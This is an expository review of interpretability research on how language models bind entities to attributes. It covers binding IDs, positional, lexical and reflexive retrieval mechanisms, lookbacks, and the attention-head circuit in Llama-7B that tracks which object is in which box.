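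| IDs exchanged | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Answer for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (7, 1) | (9, 2) | Paris |
| Countries only | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (7, 2) | (9, 1) | Bangkok |
| People only | (3, 2) | (5, 1) | (7, 1) | (9, 2) | Bangkok |
| Both | (3, 2) | (5, 1) | (7, 2) | (9, 1) | Paris |

The content stays the same in every row. Swapping the IDs on one side pairs Alice with Bangkok, and swapping them on both sides restores the original pairing.

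Researchers can't read an ID directly from a real model's activations, but they can easily estimate the difference between two ID vectors. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations at the second country in one prompt, subtracted those at the first country in another, and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the particular countries, leaving the second ID vector minus the first, which is (0, 1) in the example. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps their IDs. Feng and Steinhardt estimated a separate difference for the names.

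They then ran the four conditions on LLaMA-30b with two pairs per prompt and scored each answer against the original text:

| IDs exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Any of the three exchanges, with random vectors of equal size | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

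The values are near zero because LLaMA-30b almost always chose the other country. If it had merely lost the binding, it would have guessed between the two candidates and been right about half the time. Damage to the activations is also a poor explanation for the recovery when both sides changed, because this condition altered twice as many of them. The results with random vectors show that the direction of the change matters.

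The result also holds for statements that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." Feng and Steinhardt tested all six ways of choosing which of the three to hold fixed, which to name in the question, and which to ask for. Accuracy was 0.03 or below when they exchanged the IDs on one side, and at least 0.99 when they exchanged both.

To test whether a model could reason further with the altered pairings, the researchers gave LLaMA-65b a question with an extra step. For example, they told it that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked for the favourite colour of someone who lives in the capital city of France. Accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. It fell to between 0.24 and 0.28 when the researchers exchanged the IDs on one side, and returned to 0.71 and 0.77 when they exchanged both. The low figures are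 close to what a complete switch would produce, because with two candidate answers, a model that is right 73% of the time about the original pairing would score 27% after the switch.

### Distance between IDs, and transfer between tasks

Many vectors that never occurred in the model work as IDs, though random vectors do not. Feng and Steinhardt showed this in LLaMA-13b, again with two pairs. They first subtracted the ID difference from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same ID and reduced accuracy to chance. Then they gave each pair a new trial vector, a weighted combination of the ID differences measured in prompts with three pairs. If accuracy recovered, they counted the trial vectors as valid IDs.

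Accuracy depended mainly on the distance between the two trial vectors. The model was right about 50% of the time when they were close together and consistently accurate when they were far apart. This held for combinations with negative weights and for points outside the triangle formed by the three real IDs. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous space, in which the model can tell two pairs apart only if their IDs are far enough apart. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the IDs, since an attention score is a product of two vectors and can measure similarity.

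The same ID vectors also work across tasks. With three pairs in each capital-city prompt, the researchers removed the model's own ID differences and inserted differences they had estimated on another task:

| Task that supplied the ID vectors | Example | Accuracy on capital cities |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
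| Fruits | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name, followed by a sentence about the person's work | 0.47 |
| None (zero vector) | | 0.30 |
| None (random direction) | | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.33, and the fairest ceiling is 0.88, the method's accuracy when the vectors come from the same task. The parallel lists are the most informative case because they name all the people before any country, so the vectors cannot just mark which words share a sentence. Accuracy there dropped by only one point. The drop to 0.47 for biographies is harder to interpret. The method of estimating attribute IDs assumes that the attribute is a single token, but a biography spans many, so the drop may come from a poor estimate rather than a different kind of ID.

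### Where models of about 7 billion parameters fall

The exchange test worked better on larger Pythia and LLaMA models, and Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism only in sufficiently large ones. They do not give a size threshold, and their detailed results come from models with 13 billion or more parameters.

Later work suggests that models of about 7 billion parameters have at least part of the mechanism. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B that encodes a box's place in a list of seven. As they moved the first box's vector further along this direction, the model named the second object, then the third, and so on, though it sometimes repeated or skipped one. They report the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Float-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic.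 These edits correspond to the "people only" row of the table above, in which only the entity's ID changes.

In lists like these, a pair's place and its ID always coincide, so the edits cannot separate the two. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models retrieve an answer by combining place in the list with the queried word and a direct pointer to the answer.

### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that a model solves without binding IDs. The prompt assigns letters to two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then presents a film review and asks for the letter that fits. Because the options come first, the model has to bind each letter to its option before it sees the review. LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions.

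The test used two prompts that differed only in their letters. In the first, C stood for Negative and A for Positive, and the second swapped the letters. The researchers copied activations from the second prompt into the first, starting at the end of each line. Both prompts have the same last token of "Negative", which is "ative", and the same whitespace after it. Under the binding ID hypothesis, the activations there should hold only the option and the ID of the first pair. These match in the two prompts, so copying the activations should change nothing.

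Copying the activations at the last piece of the option and the whitespace almost completely reversed the model's answers. These activations must therefore contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. In the same way, a model using direct binding would write "Alice" into the vector at "France".

The paper does not establish why the model uses direct binding here. The order of the items cannot be the whole reason, because Alice also comes before France in the capital-city task, where the model does not use direct binding. The multiple-choice task also used a different model, tulu-13b, so part of the difference could be due to that model's additional training rather than the multiple-choice format.

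### Two bindings on one token

Binding IDs are simplest when each token belongs to one pair. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences in which a token belongs to two pairs, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" must be bound to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming. The models then had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the answer is "drinks".

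Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B also often made mistakes. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that even 75% accuracy would not show success, because a model would reach it by storing one of the two bindings and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Llama-3.1-8B, the only mid-sized model they mention, did not answer with a food or drink in most trials, so they did not report a score for it.

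Two control conditions suggest that the shared token causes the difficulty. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has one object and two people but lets the model store each binding at a different name.

The failure is surprising because a single token can hold information about two entities. In Qwen3-32B, Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on lists of characters and found that the tokens describing one character also encode the trait of the character before. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the vectors at Bob's sentence encode that the previous person is tall, in a direction largely separate from the one for Bob's own trait. However, the model did not use this copy to answer questions about Alice. Changing Alice's trait in her own sentence changed the model's answer to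 whether anyone on the list was tall, but changing only the copy at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The same pattern held when they asked the model to name the tall character.

This fits Feng and Steinhardt's claim that the information about a pair is stored at the pair's own tokens, at least for questions that look up a single fact. The claim does not hold for questions about how neighbours relate. When Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model who came after Alice, changing the copy at the next character's sentence shifted the answer.

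### How a question finds the matching ID

Feng and Steinhardt explain how activations store a binding, but not how the model makes the IDs. They also don't explain how a question about Bob leads the model to the country with Bob's ID, though they speculate about attention heads.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested a version of that speculation in four models. If attention does the matching, the query at the end of the prompt should contain the ID of the pair being asked about, and the keys at the boxes and objects should contain the IDs of their own pairs. The head would then attend most where the IDs match.

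The researchers used prompts about three boxes, with an instruction to swap two boxes' contents before the question. They identified a group of heads that control which pair the model retrieves from. For each ID, they averaged the heads' query vectors at the end of the prompt and key vectors at the boxes and objects over 100 prompts with random words. They used the differences between these averages to shift a query or a key from one ID to another. Shifting only the query or only the keys should redirect attention to another pair, while matching shifts in both should cancel out.

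The table gives the share of cases in which the pair that received the most attention changed to the intended one:

| What they shifted | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Query | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys together | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Gemma-2-9B fits the prediction well. Each shift alone redirected attention, and the two nearly cancelled when combined. The output changed accordingly. Shifting the query raised the intended answer's logit by 4.25 points relative to the original answer's, compared with 0.48 for a shift in a random direction.

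The other three models fit less well. In the two Llama models, changing the keys worked but changing the query did not, and the combined shift failed to cancel. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. That leaves open where a head that compares IDs gets the wanted ID. They note as a limitation that the query may hold it in a form that a difference of averages cannot capture. In Gemma-3-12B they see a weaker version of Gemma-2-9B's pattern, but the figures are so close to the random ones that this is hard to confirm. Matching by ID therefore has clear support in one of the four models.

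### How binding mechanisms emerge in training

Transformers have no built-in binding IDs, so they have to learn them in training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to study the conditions under which this happens. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the network had to answer with the attribute of the last name, here "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and their pairings were new in every sequence, so the network could not rely on memorised pairings.

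To look for binding IDs, researchers averaged the model's vectors at the final token over many sequences that asked about the first entity-attribute pair, then did the same for the second pair. In each new sequence, they subtracted the average for the pair being asked about from the final token's vector and added the average for the other pair. The flip rate is the share of sequences in which the model then gave the other pair's attribute. The new sequences used names that were not in the averages, so a high flip rate means that the signal does not depend on the particular name.

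The flip rate depended strongly on how varied the training data was. It was 100% in the most varied setting, where any token could be a name in one sequence and an attribute in another, and 44% when every token always had the same role in training. With a vocabulary of only five tokens it was 23%, and with larger vocabularies it was at or near 100%. The architecture made no difference. A standard transformer with the configuration of GPT-2 small and a network made only of MLP layers that received all the tokens at once both reached 100%.

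This evidence is for a weaker property than the one Feng and Steinhardt tested. The flip rate shows that the final token carries an abstract signal of which pair the question is about, but not that the pair's attribute carries a matching tag. Because the sequences always had the same five positions, the signal could be as simple as "answer with the fourth token".

Li and Webb studied a related task in more detail, in which the network had to infer whether an example followed the pattern ABA or ABB and then complete a new sequence with the same pattern. High accuracy did not guarantee an abstract mechanism. A network trained with 100 tokens and two patterns generalised well to new sequences but had a flip rate of only 5%, which suggests that it relied on statistics about particular tokens. With ten patterns, the flip rate was 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the abstract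 mechanism when training continued long after they had solved the task.

In this second task, a smaller network developed the mechanism more readily. With 50 tokens, a network of 0.5 million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the task, while one of 86 million had a rate of 0%. This seems to contradict the finding that only larger Pythia and LLaMA models use binding IDs, but a network trained on one narrow task can use all its capacity for it, whereas a language model has to learn binding along with everything else in its training text. Li and Webb note that it is unclear how far their results apply to large models with mixed training data.

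Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed the process step by step in a transformer of 37.8 million parameters. It read 17-line programs made of assignments such as "b = 8" and "q = b" and had to give the value of one variable, which could require following up to four assignments. Learning went through three phases:

- In the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
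- Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network learned to answer with the number in the first line or, less reliably, the second. This often worked because long chains of assignments tend to start early in the program.
- From about step 34,000, accuracy rose above 99% as the network learned to follow the chains.

In the trained network, the vector at the end of a line such as "b = 8" stores the variable's name and value in separate sets of directions. When Wu and colleagues swapped only one of these sets between two programs, the answer changed as intended in 92% of cases for values and 87% for names. Storing the name with the value resembles direct binding more than binding IDs. Training can therefore produce either mechanism, and the studies do not yet show which tasks or data favour each.

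The network also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it usually took the number directly from there, and the general mechanism overrode this only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. If pretrained models develop in a similar way, an experiment on easy prompts might find a shortcut and miss the binding that harder prompts would reveal.

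## How a model finds the bound entity when asked

Binding IDs explain how a model can record that Bob goes with Thailand, but not what the ID consists of or how a question about Bob leads the model to it. Research since 2024 suggests the ID is mostly a position in a list. Bob's pair is second, so when asked about Bob, the model looks for the second country. This works well in short lists. In longer ones, models confuse neighbouring positions in the middle and depend more on the words themselves.

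### Place in the list

Dai and colleagues found the direction that encodes a box's place in the list using principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the vectors at the box's letter in the question, such as "Z" in "Box Z contains the", from 1,000 prompts. In Llama-2-7B the direction was clearest at layer 8.

In one prompt the boxes held, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, and the question was about the first box. Moving its vector along the direction in six equal steps made the model answer "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". Dai and colleagues suggest that "map" repeats and "coat" is missing because each place in the order covers a range of the direction, so a fixed-size step can stay inside one range or jump over the next.

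A box later in the list is also further along in the text, so the direction might have encoded token position rather than order. This was checked by adding filler text of varying length before the list, which moves every box without changing the order. The boxes' values on the direction correlated strongly with their order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

The direction encodes order even when there is nothing to bind. When the prompt mentioned the same objects and boxes without putting any object in a box, the objects' and boxes' values along it still rose together almost as closely as before. Apparently the model numbers items in the order they appear. Binding a box to its object may then mean giving both the same number. The study covers only how the model processes the question, so it does not show how the model assigns the numbers while reading the list.

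### Lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced such numbers from the story to the answer in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which are all larger than mid-sized models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

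The researchers call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies a piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some content that may be useful later (the payload). The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position that will need the content. Attention then matches the pointer, which forms the query, with the address, which forms the key, and brings the payload forward. To answer a question about Bob and the bottle, the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

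1. The model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance.
2. The vector at "beer" collects the numbers of Bob and the bottle as an address. Its payload is beer's own number, "first drink".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and their numbers reach the final position as a pointer. The first lookback uses them to retrieve "first drink".
4. That number becomes the pointer for a second lookback, which retrieves the word "beer".

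The clearest evidence comes from patching the vector at the final position. In the original story, Carla's drink comes second and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story mentions Carla first and uses new drinks, so the correct answer there is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final vector from the second story into the original. When they copied it from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so the vector already contained the answer. When they copied it from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. Carla's drink came first in the second story, so the vector at these layers must have carried the position "first drink" rather than a particular word.

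They also swapped the vectors at the characters and objects. Swapping them in layers 20 to 34 redirected the answer, but only if the vectors at the drinks were held fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, much as the answers recovered when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs of both people and countries.

The stories never contain more than two drinks, so these results cannot show whether a model could tell the ninth item from the tenth.

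### Three mechanisms in one patch

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is the set of entities in one clause, such as Ann and ale. They compared three kinds of information that the final position could use to find the answer: the group's place in the list, the queried word, and a direct pointer to the answer. On an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same word, so they built pairs of prompts in which the three disagree:

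| Group | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They copied the vector at the final position from the second prompt into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that vector carries:

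- With the positional mechanism, it carries "second group", because Ann is in the second group of the second prompt. The second group of the original is Joe's, so the model answers "jam".
- With the lexical mechanism, it carries the queried word, "Ann". In the original Ann loves ale, so the model answers "ale".
- With the reflexive mechanism, it carries a pointer to "pie". That word also occurs in the original, so the model answers "pie".

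If the patch has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because the lexical one fails when the answer comes before the queried word. For "What does Tim love?", the vector at "tea" can include the word "Tim", which came earlier, and attention can find the position that contains "Tim". For "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", but the vector there cannot include "tea", because attention only reaches backwards. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model copies a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea". The "tea" in the question then picks up this pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the final position, where it directs attention back to "Tim".

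The seven-box prompts from the start of this article also put the answer before the queried word. If the proposal is right, a model cannot answer them lexically and must use the box's position, a direct pointer, or both.

The prompts in the table cannot distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the word "pie" itself. To test this, the researchers replaced the second prompt's answer with a word that is not in the original, such as "cod". If the copied vector contained the word, the model should now answer "cod". It did not at the layer used for the main experiments, but it did one layer later, after retrieval had taken place. The result at the later layer also rules out the possibility that the model suppresses words missing from the prompt.

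Attention knockout in Gemma-2-2B gives further support. When the question named a box and asked for its contents, blocking attention from the box's letter in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the question named an object and asked for its box, which comes later in the sentence, accuracy was still 90% even with attention from the object's name to every entity in the list blocked in all layers. A lexical search can start from the word in the question alone, whereas the reflexive pointer first has to be fetched from the list.

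### The middle of long lists

The study covers nine instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, genres and instruments. Only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten tasks, which also included laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries.

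With 20 groups, the positional mechanism explained nearly all answers when the copied place was at the start or end of the list, but only about 20% in the middle in Gemma-2-2B. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the copied place, so the positional signal in the middle of the list was blurred rather than absent. The pattern was similar across the nine models, though in the Qwen family the positional mechanism was stronger in larger models.

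Longer lists also mean longer prompts. To separate the two effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until they were as long as the 20-group prompts. The results changed only slightly, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. But when the filler between the groups totaled about 10,000 tokens, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened. They suggest that this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

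Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found the same weakness in the middle of the list with a different analysis, although the two papers share an author, Geiger. The team gave Gemma-2-2B lists of ten groups and tested pairs of prompts by copying the final vector from each prompt into the other. A pair passed if both answers matched the positional mechanism's prediction. Only 24% of pairs passed. This understates how often the mechanism works, because one unreliable prompt is enough to make a pair fail. If the mechanism worked perfectly for four groups out of ten and never for the others, only about 16% of pairs would pass.

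They then searched for a large set of prompts in which nearly every pair passes, and found one made up mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, leaving out the fourth to the ninth. When they sorted new prompts by the queried group's place alone, 81% of the pairs in the reliable set passed. Sorting by features of the model's activations raised this to 97%, so whether a pair passes depends on more than the queried group's place.

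### Combining the three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly the patched model favours the answer from each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; P, σ(P)²) + w_lex(L) · [i = L] + w_ref(R) · [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example above). [i = L] is 1 for group L and 0 for every other group, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each contribute to only one group. The positional term N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ(P) can vary with P. The weights and the width are fitted to the model's behaviour.

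The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower near the end. The formula simplifies by treating the mechanisms as additive, because in the model the lexical spike grew when it was close to the positional group and shrank when it was close to the reflexive one.

To fit and test the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for every combination of P, L and R in a list of 20 groups. They turned the scores of the 20 candidate answers into probabilities and averaged them over the 150 runs. This gave 8,000 average distributions, of which they used 70% for fitting and 15% for testing. They then compared the predicted distribution p with the model's distribution q by Jensen–Shannon similarity:

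similarity = 1 − ½ KL(p ‖ m) − ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, here with logarithms to base 2. The result is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
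|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on group P | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's summary reports these results as 95% agreement with the model's next-token distributions. This figure is an average similarity of 0.95, not the share of answers the formula predicts. Visibly different distributions can still score this high. For example, if the model gave two candidates 80% and 20% and the formula gave them 55% and 45%, the similarity would be about 0.95.

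The paper contrasts this 0.95 with 0.44 for the older view that models use place alone. That comparison is harsh on the older view, which is represented by a model that puts all the probability on one group and does worse than giving every group an equal chance. A positional term that can spread over neighbouring groups scores 0.76 on average on its own. About three fifths of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the positional signal to blur, and the rest from the lexical and reflexive terms. The table shows that dropping the reflexive term lowers the score substantially when the answer comes first in its group, and dropping the lexical term does so when the answer comes last.

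The researchers tested the formula less broadly than the mechanisms themselves, fitting it only for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on the music task and a similar one about sports. It scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in the other three cases. The formula also describes averages over patched runs, in which the three mechanisms usually point to different groups, whereas on an ordinary question they point to the same one. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer that both pointed to.

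### A grid for entities and relations

A single number per group is not enough if a text states several facts about each person. Suppose Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To find where Jose lives, a model has to identify both the person and the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the model uses two numbers, an entity index and a relation index. Berlin would have entity index 2, for Jose, and relation index 2, for "lives in".

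They took the vectors at such attributes from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and used regression to find the few directions that best predict the two indices. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted on the two strongest directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with the person varying along one axis and the relation along the other.

The model also uses the grid. Dai and colleagues moved the vector at an attribute such as "Berlin" to different points on this plane and then asked a question whose answer was "Berlin". The logit for "Berlin" was highest when the vector was inside Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Disturbing the attributes' vectors along the grid's directions lowered accuracy substantially, but doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

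The researchers asked questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never name the relation. The model seems to take the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose" and combine them at the final position. When the researchers changed the relation index at "Perm", the logit of the original answer fell and the logit of the answer in the neighbouring cell rose.

The relation index is more than a count of words. The grid kept its shape when the text gave the later people's attributes in a shuffled order, so a relation kept its index from its first mention. Relations with similar meanings also had similar coordinates, which order alone would not explain.

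The evidence that different texts share one grid is weaker. Directions learned from one topic often predicted the indices poorly on another. Shifting the vectors improved the fit, but the researchers estimated a separate shift for each cell, which would improve the fit even if the two grids had little in common.

### Order and words in queries and keys

If attention finds the answer by matching, the signals should appear in its queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. They kept the nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. For each head they computed

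ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matching boxes − average of q kᵀ for other boxes

where q is the head's query vector at the final position and k is its key vector at a box's letter. Each product q kᵀ is a table of how every entry of the query combines with every entry of the key. Subtracting one average from the other leaves only the combinations that depend on the match. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object and shuffled its place in the list. To isolate the word, they compared two prompts that differ only in the queried object, such as "jam" and "pen", in the same box and at the same place.

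Order took up only two or three dimensions of a head's query and key space, and the word took up nine or ten. In both cases the queries and keys for the same group lined up. Swapping the order part of the keys between the correct box and another one moved some of the attention to the other box. Swapping the word part also moved some, and swapping both moved most of it. The same swap in random directions had a negligible effect.

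This supports the view that individual heads use both the positional and the lexical mechanism, in a setting where the answer comes last and the lexical mechanism should be strong. The method left part of the attention scores unexplained, and it finds only signals that a researcher already knows to look for.

The result also helps with a puzzle from Oh and Demberg, who could redirect attention in Llama-3.1-8B by shifting the keys from one ID to another but not by shifting the query. Lee and colleagues show that the query in that model does contain order information, in a form that matches the keys. However, they changed only the keys, so there is still no direct evidence that changing the order information in a Llama query redirects attention.

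### Whether place is enough

The accounts agree that the final position first receives information about where to look for the answer, and only later the answer. They disagree about how much of this first kind of information is order of mention. Zhou (2026) makes the strongest case for order in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, arguing that models represent the fact a question asks about by its order of mention and not by the name in the question.

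Zhou measured how the vector at the final position changes when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to the same vector when the question is about the first fact of a new list, with new names and foods, should make the model answer with the second fact. Across all twelve possible switches in lists of four facts, the model gave the intended answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. Adding the change measured in the new list itself worked in 92% to 97% of cases.

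The number gives the fact's place in the sequence, not the name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In all three models, in at least 96% of such cases, the vector for a question about the person was closer to the typical vector for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place. This refines the ordering ID description, in which the IDs number the characters and objects themselves.

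Zhou also suggests that spacing explains the blur in the middle. In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for successive places lie closer and closer together. Adding the average change reaches a place more easily when that place is further from its nearest neighbour, and this distance explained 82% of the variation in success within models. Success was highest for the first fact, fell towards the middle, and in most lists rose slightly at the end.

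These results conflict less with the three mechanisms than Zhou's main claim suggests. Averaging over many names and foods removes any signal tied to a particular word, so the test measures the effect of order alone and cannot detect the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In a second test, Zhou replaced the whole final vector with one from a list of different words. The model then used the place that the other list's question asked about in 51% to 81% of cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same behaviour when the words that the other two mechanisms pointed to did not occur in the prompt. Zhou does report that, with the names held fixed, the identity of the person asked about explained little of the final vector beyond what place already explained. This suggests that place dominates in lists of four, and Zhou accepts that long lists also involve the other two mechanisms.

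The lexical mechanism is harder to reconcile with Feng and Steinhardt's stronger claim that only the binding ID affects which attribute a model retrieves. A model that searches for the word "Ann" uses the pair's content rather than an abstract tag. With two or three pairs, the difference would be hard to detect because position is a reliable cue.

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on training. Zhou examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 5 billion tokens of training, the final vector seemed to reflect the name in the question. By 42 billion tokens it reflected the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. Training on images can have the opposite effect. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applies the patching method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to lists of up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied mainly on place, while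 models also trained on images mostly matched the content, even when the test was in text.

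## The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box, and found that 72 attention heads in four groups retrieve the object. The first three groups pass the position of the correct object from token to token, and the last group uses that position to find the object and copy it.

The prompts are the seven-box prompts described at the start of this article. Each box holds one single-token object, and no object moves. Llama-7B answers 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing.

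### Tracing back from the output

Path patching needs a second prompt that lacks the information behind the original answer. Prakash and colleagues paired each of 300 prompts with one that had randomly chosen objects, box labels and question. To find the heads that affect the output directly, they replaced what each head sends straight to the output at the last token with its value from the second prompt. The 50 heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer became Group A. They then worked backward one step at a time, finding ten heads that influence where Group A attends (Group B), 25 that supply information to Group B (Group C), and five that supply information to Group C (Group D).

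Path patching only ranks heads, so the researchers had to choose these group sizes themselves, and some of the 90 heads could have been redundant. To prune them, they measured how much each head v contributes to the circuit C after a set K of other heads has gone:

contribution of v = [F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)] / F(C without K and v)

F is accuracy. If the circuit scored 60% without K and 57% without K and v, v's contribution would be (0.60 − 0.57)/0.57, or about 5%. K is necessary because similar heads can replace one another, and removing one of 50 may not change accuracy while the other 49 remain. So the researchers first removed up to 30% of the group, choosing the heads whose absence made v's contribution largest. They then dropped every head that contributed less than 1%, which left 72.

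| Group | Name | Token where it acts | What it mainly attends to | Heads before and after pruning | Layers (counted from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Value Fetcher | Last token | The correct object | 50, 40 | 14 to 29 |
| B | Position Transmitter | Last token | The box label in the question | 10, 7 | 11 to 19 |
| C | Position Detector | The box label in the question | The earlier mention of that label | 25, 20 | 1 to 13 |
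| D | Structure Reader | The earlier mention of the label | Tokens in its own clause | 5, 5 | 8 to 12 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the names of Groups B and C, but the paper's appendix and its description of what each group does match the table. Each of the 72 entries is a head at a particular token. Four heads belong to more than one group, so the circuit uses 67 different heads out of Llama-7B's 1,024.

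### One prompt through the circuit

Suppose a prompt begins "The apple is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the". At the first "F", Group D heads attend to the words of the clause and add what they collect to the residual stream. At the last "F", Group C heads attend back to the first "F" and copy information about where the right object is. Group B heads at the final "the" attend to the last "F" and copy that information from it. Group A heads, also at the final "the", use the information in their queries, which match the key at "apple". They then attend to "apple" and copy it to the output.

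On this account, the word "apple" moves only once, directly from its own token to the last position. Until then, the heads pass on only its place in the list, which is first. The larger models in the lookback study also move information about place to the last position before they retrieve a word.

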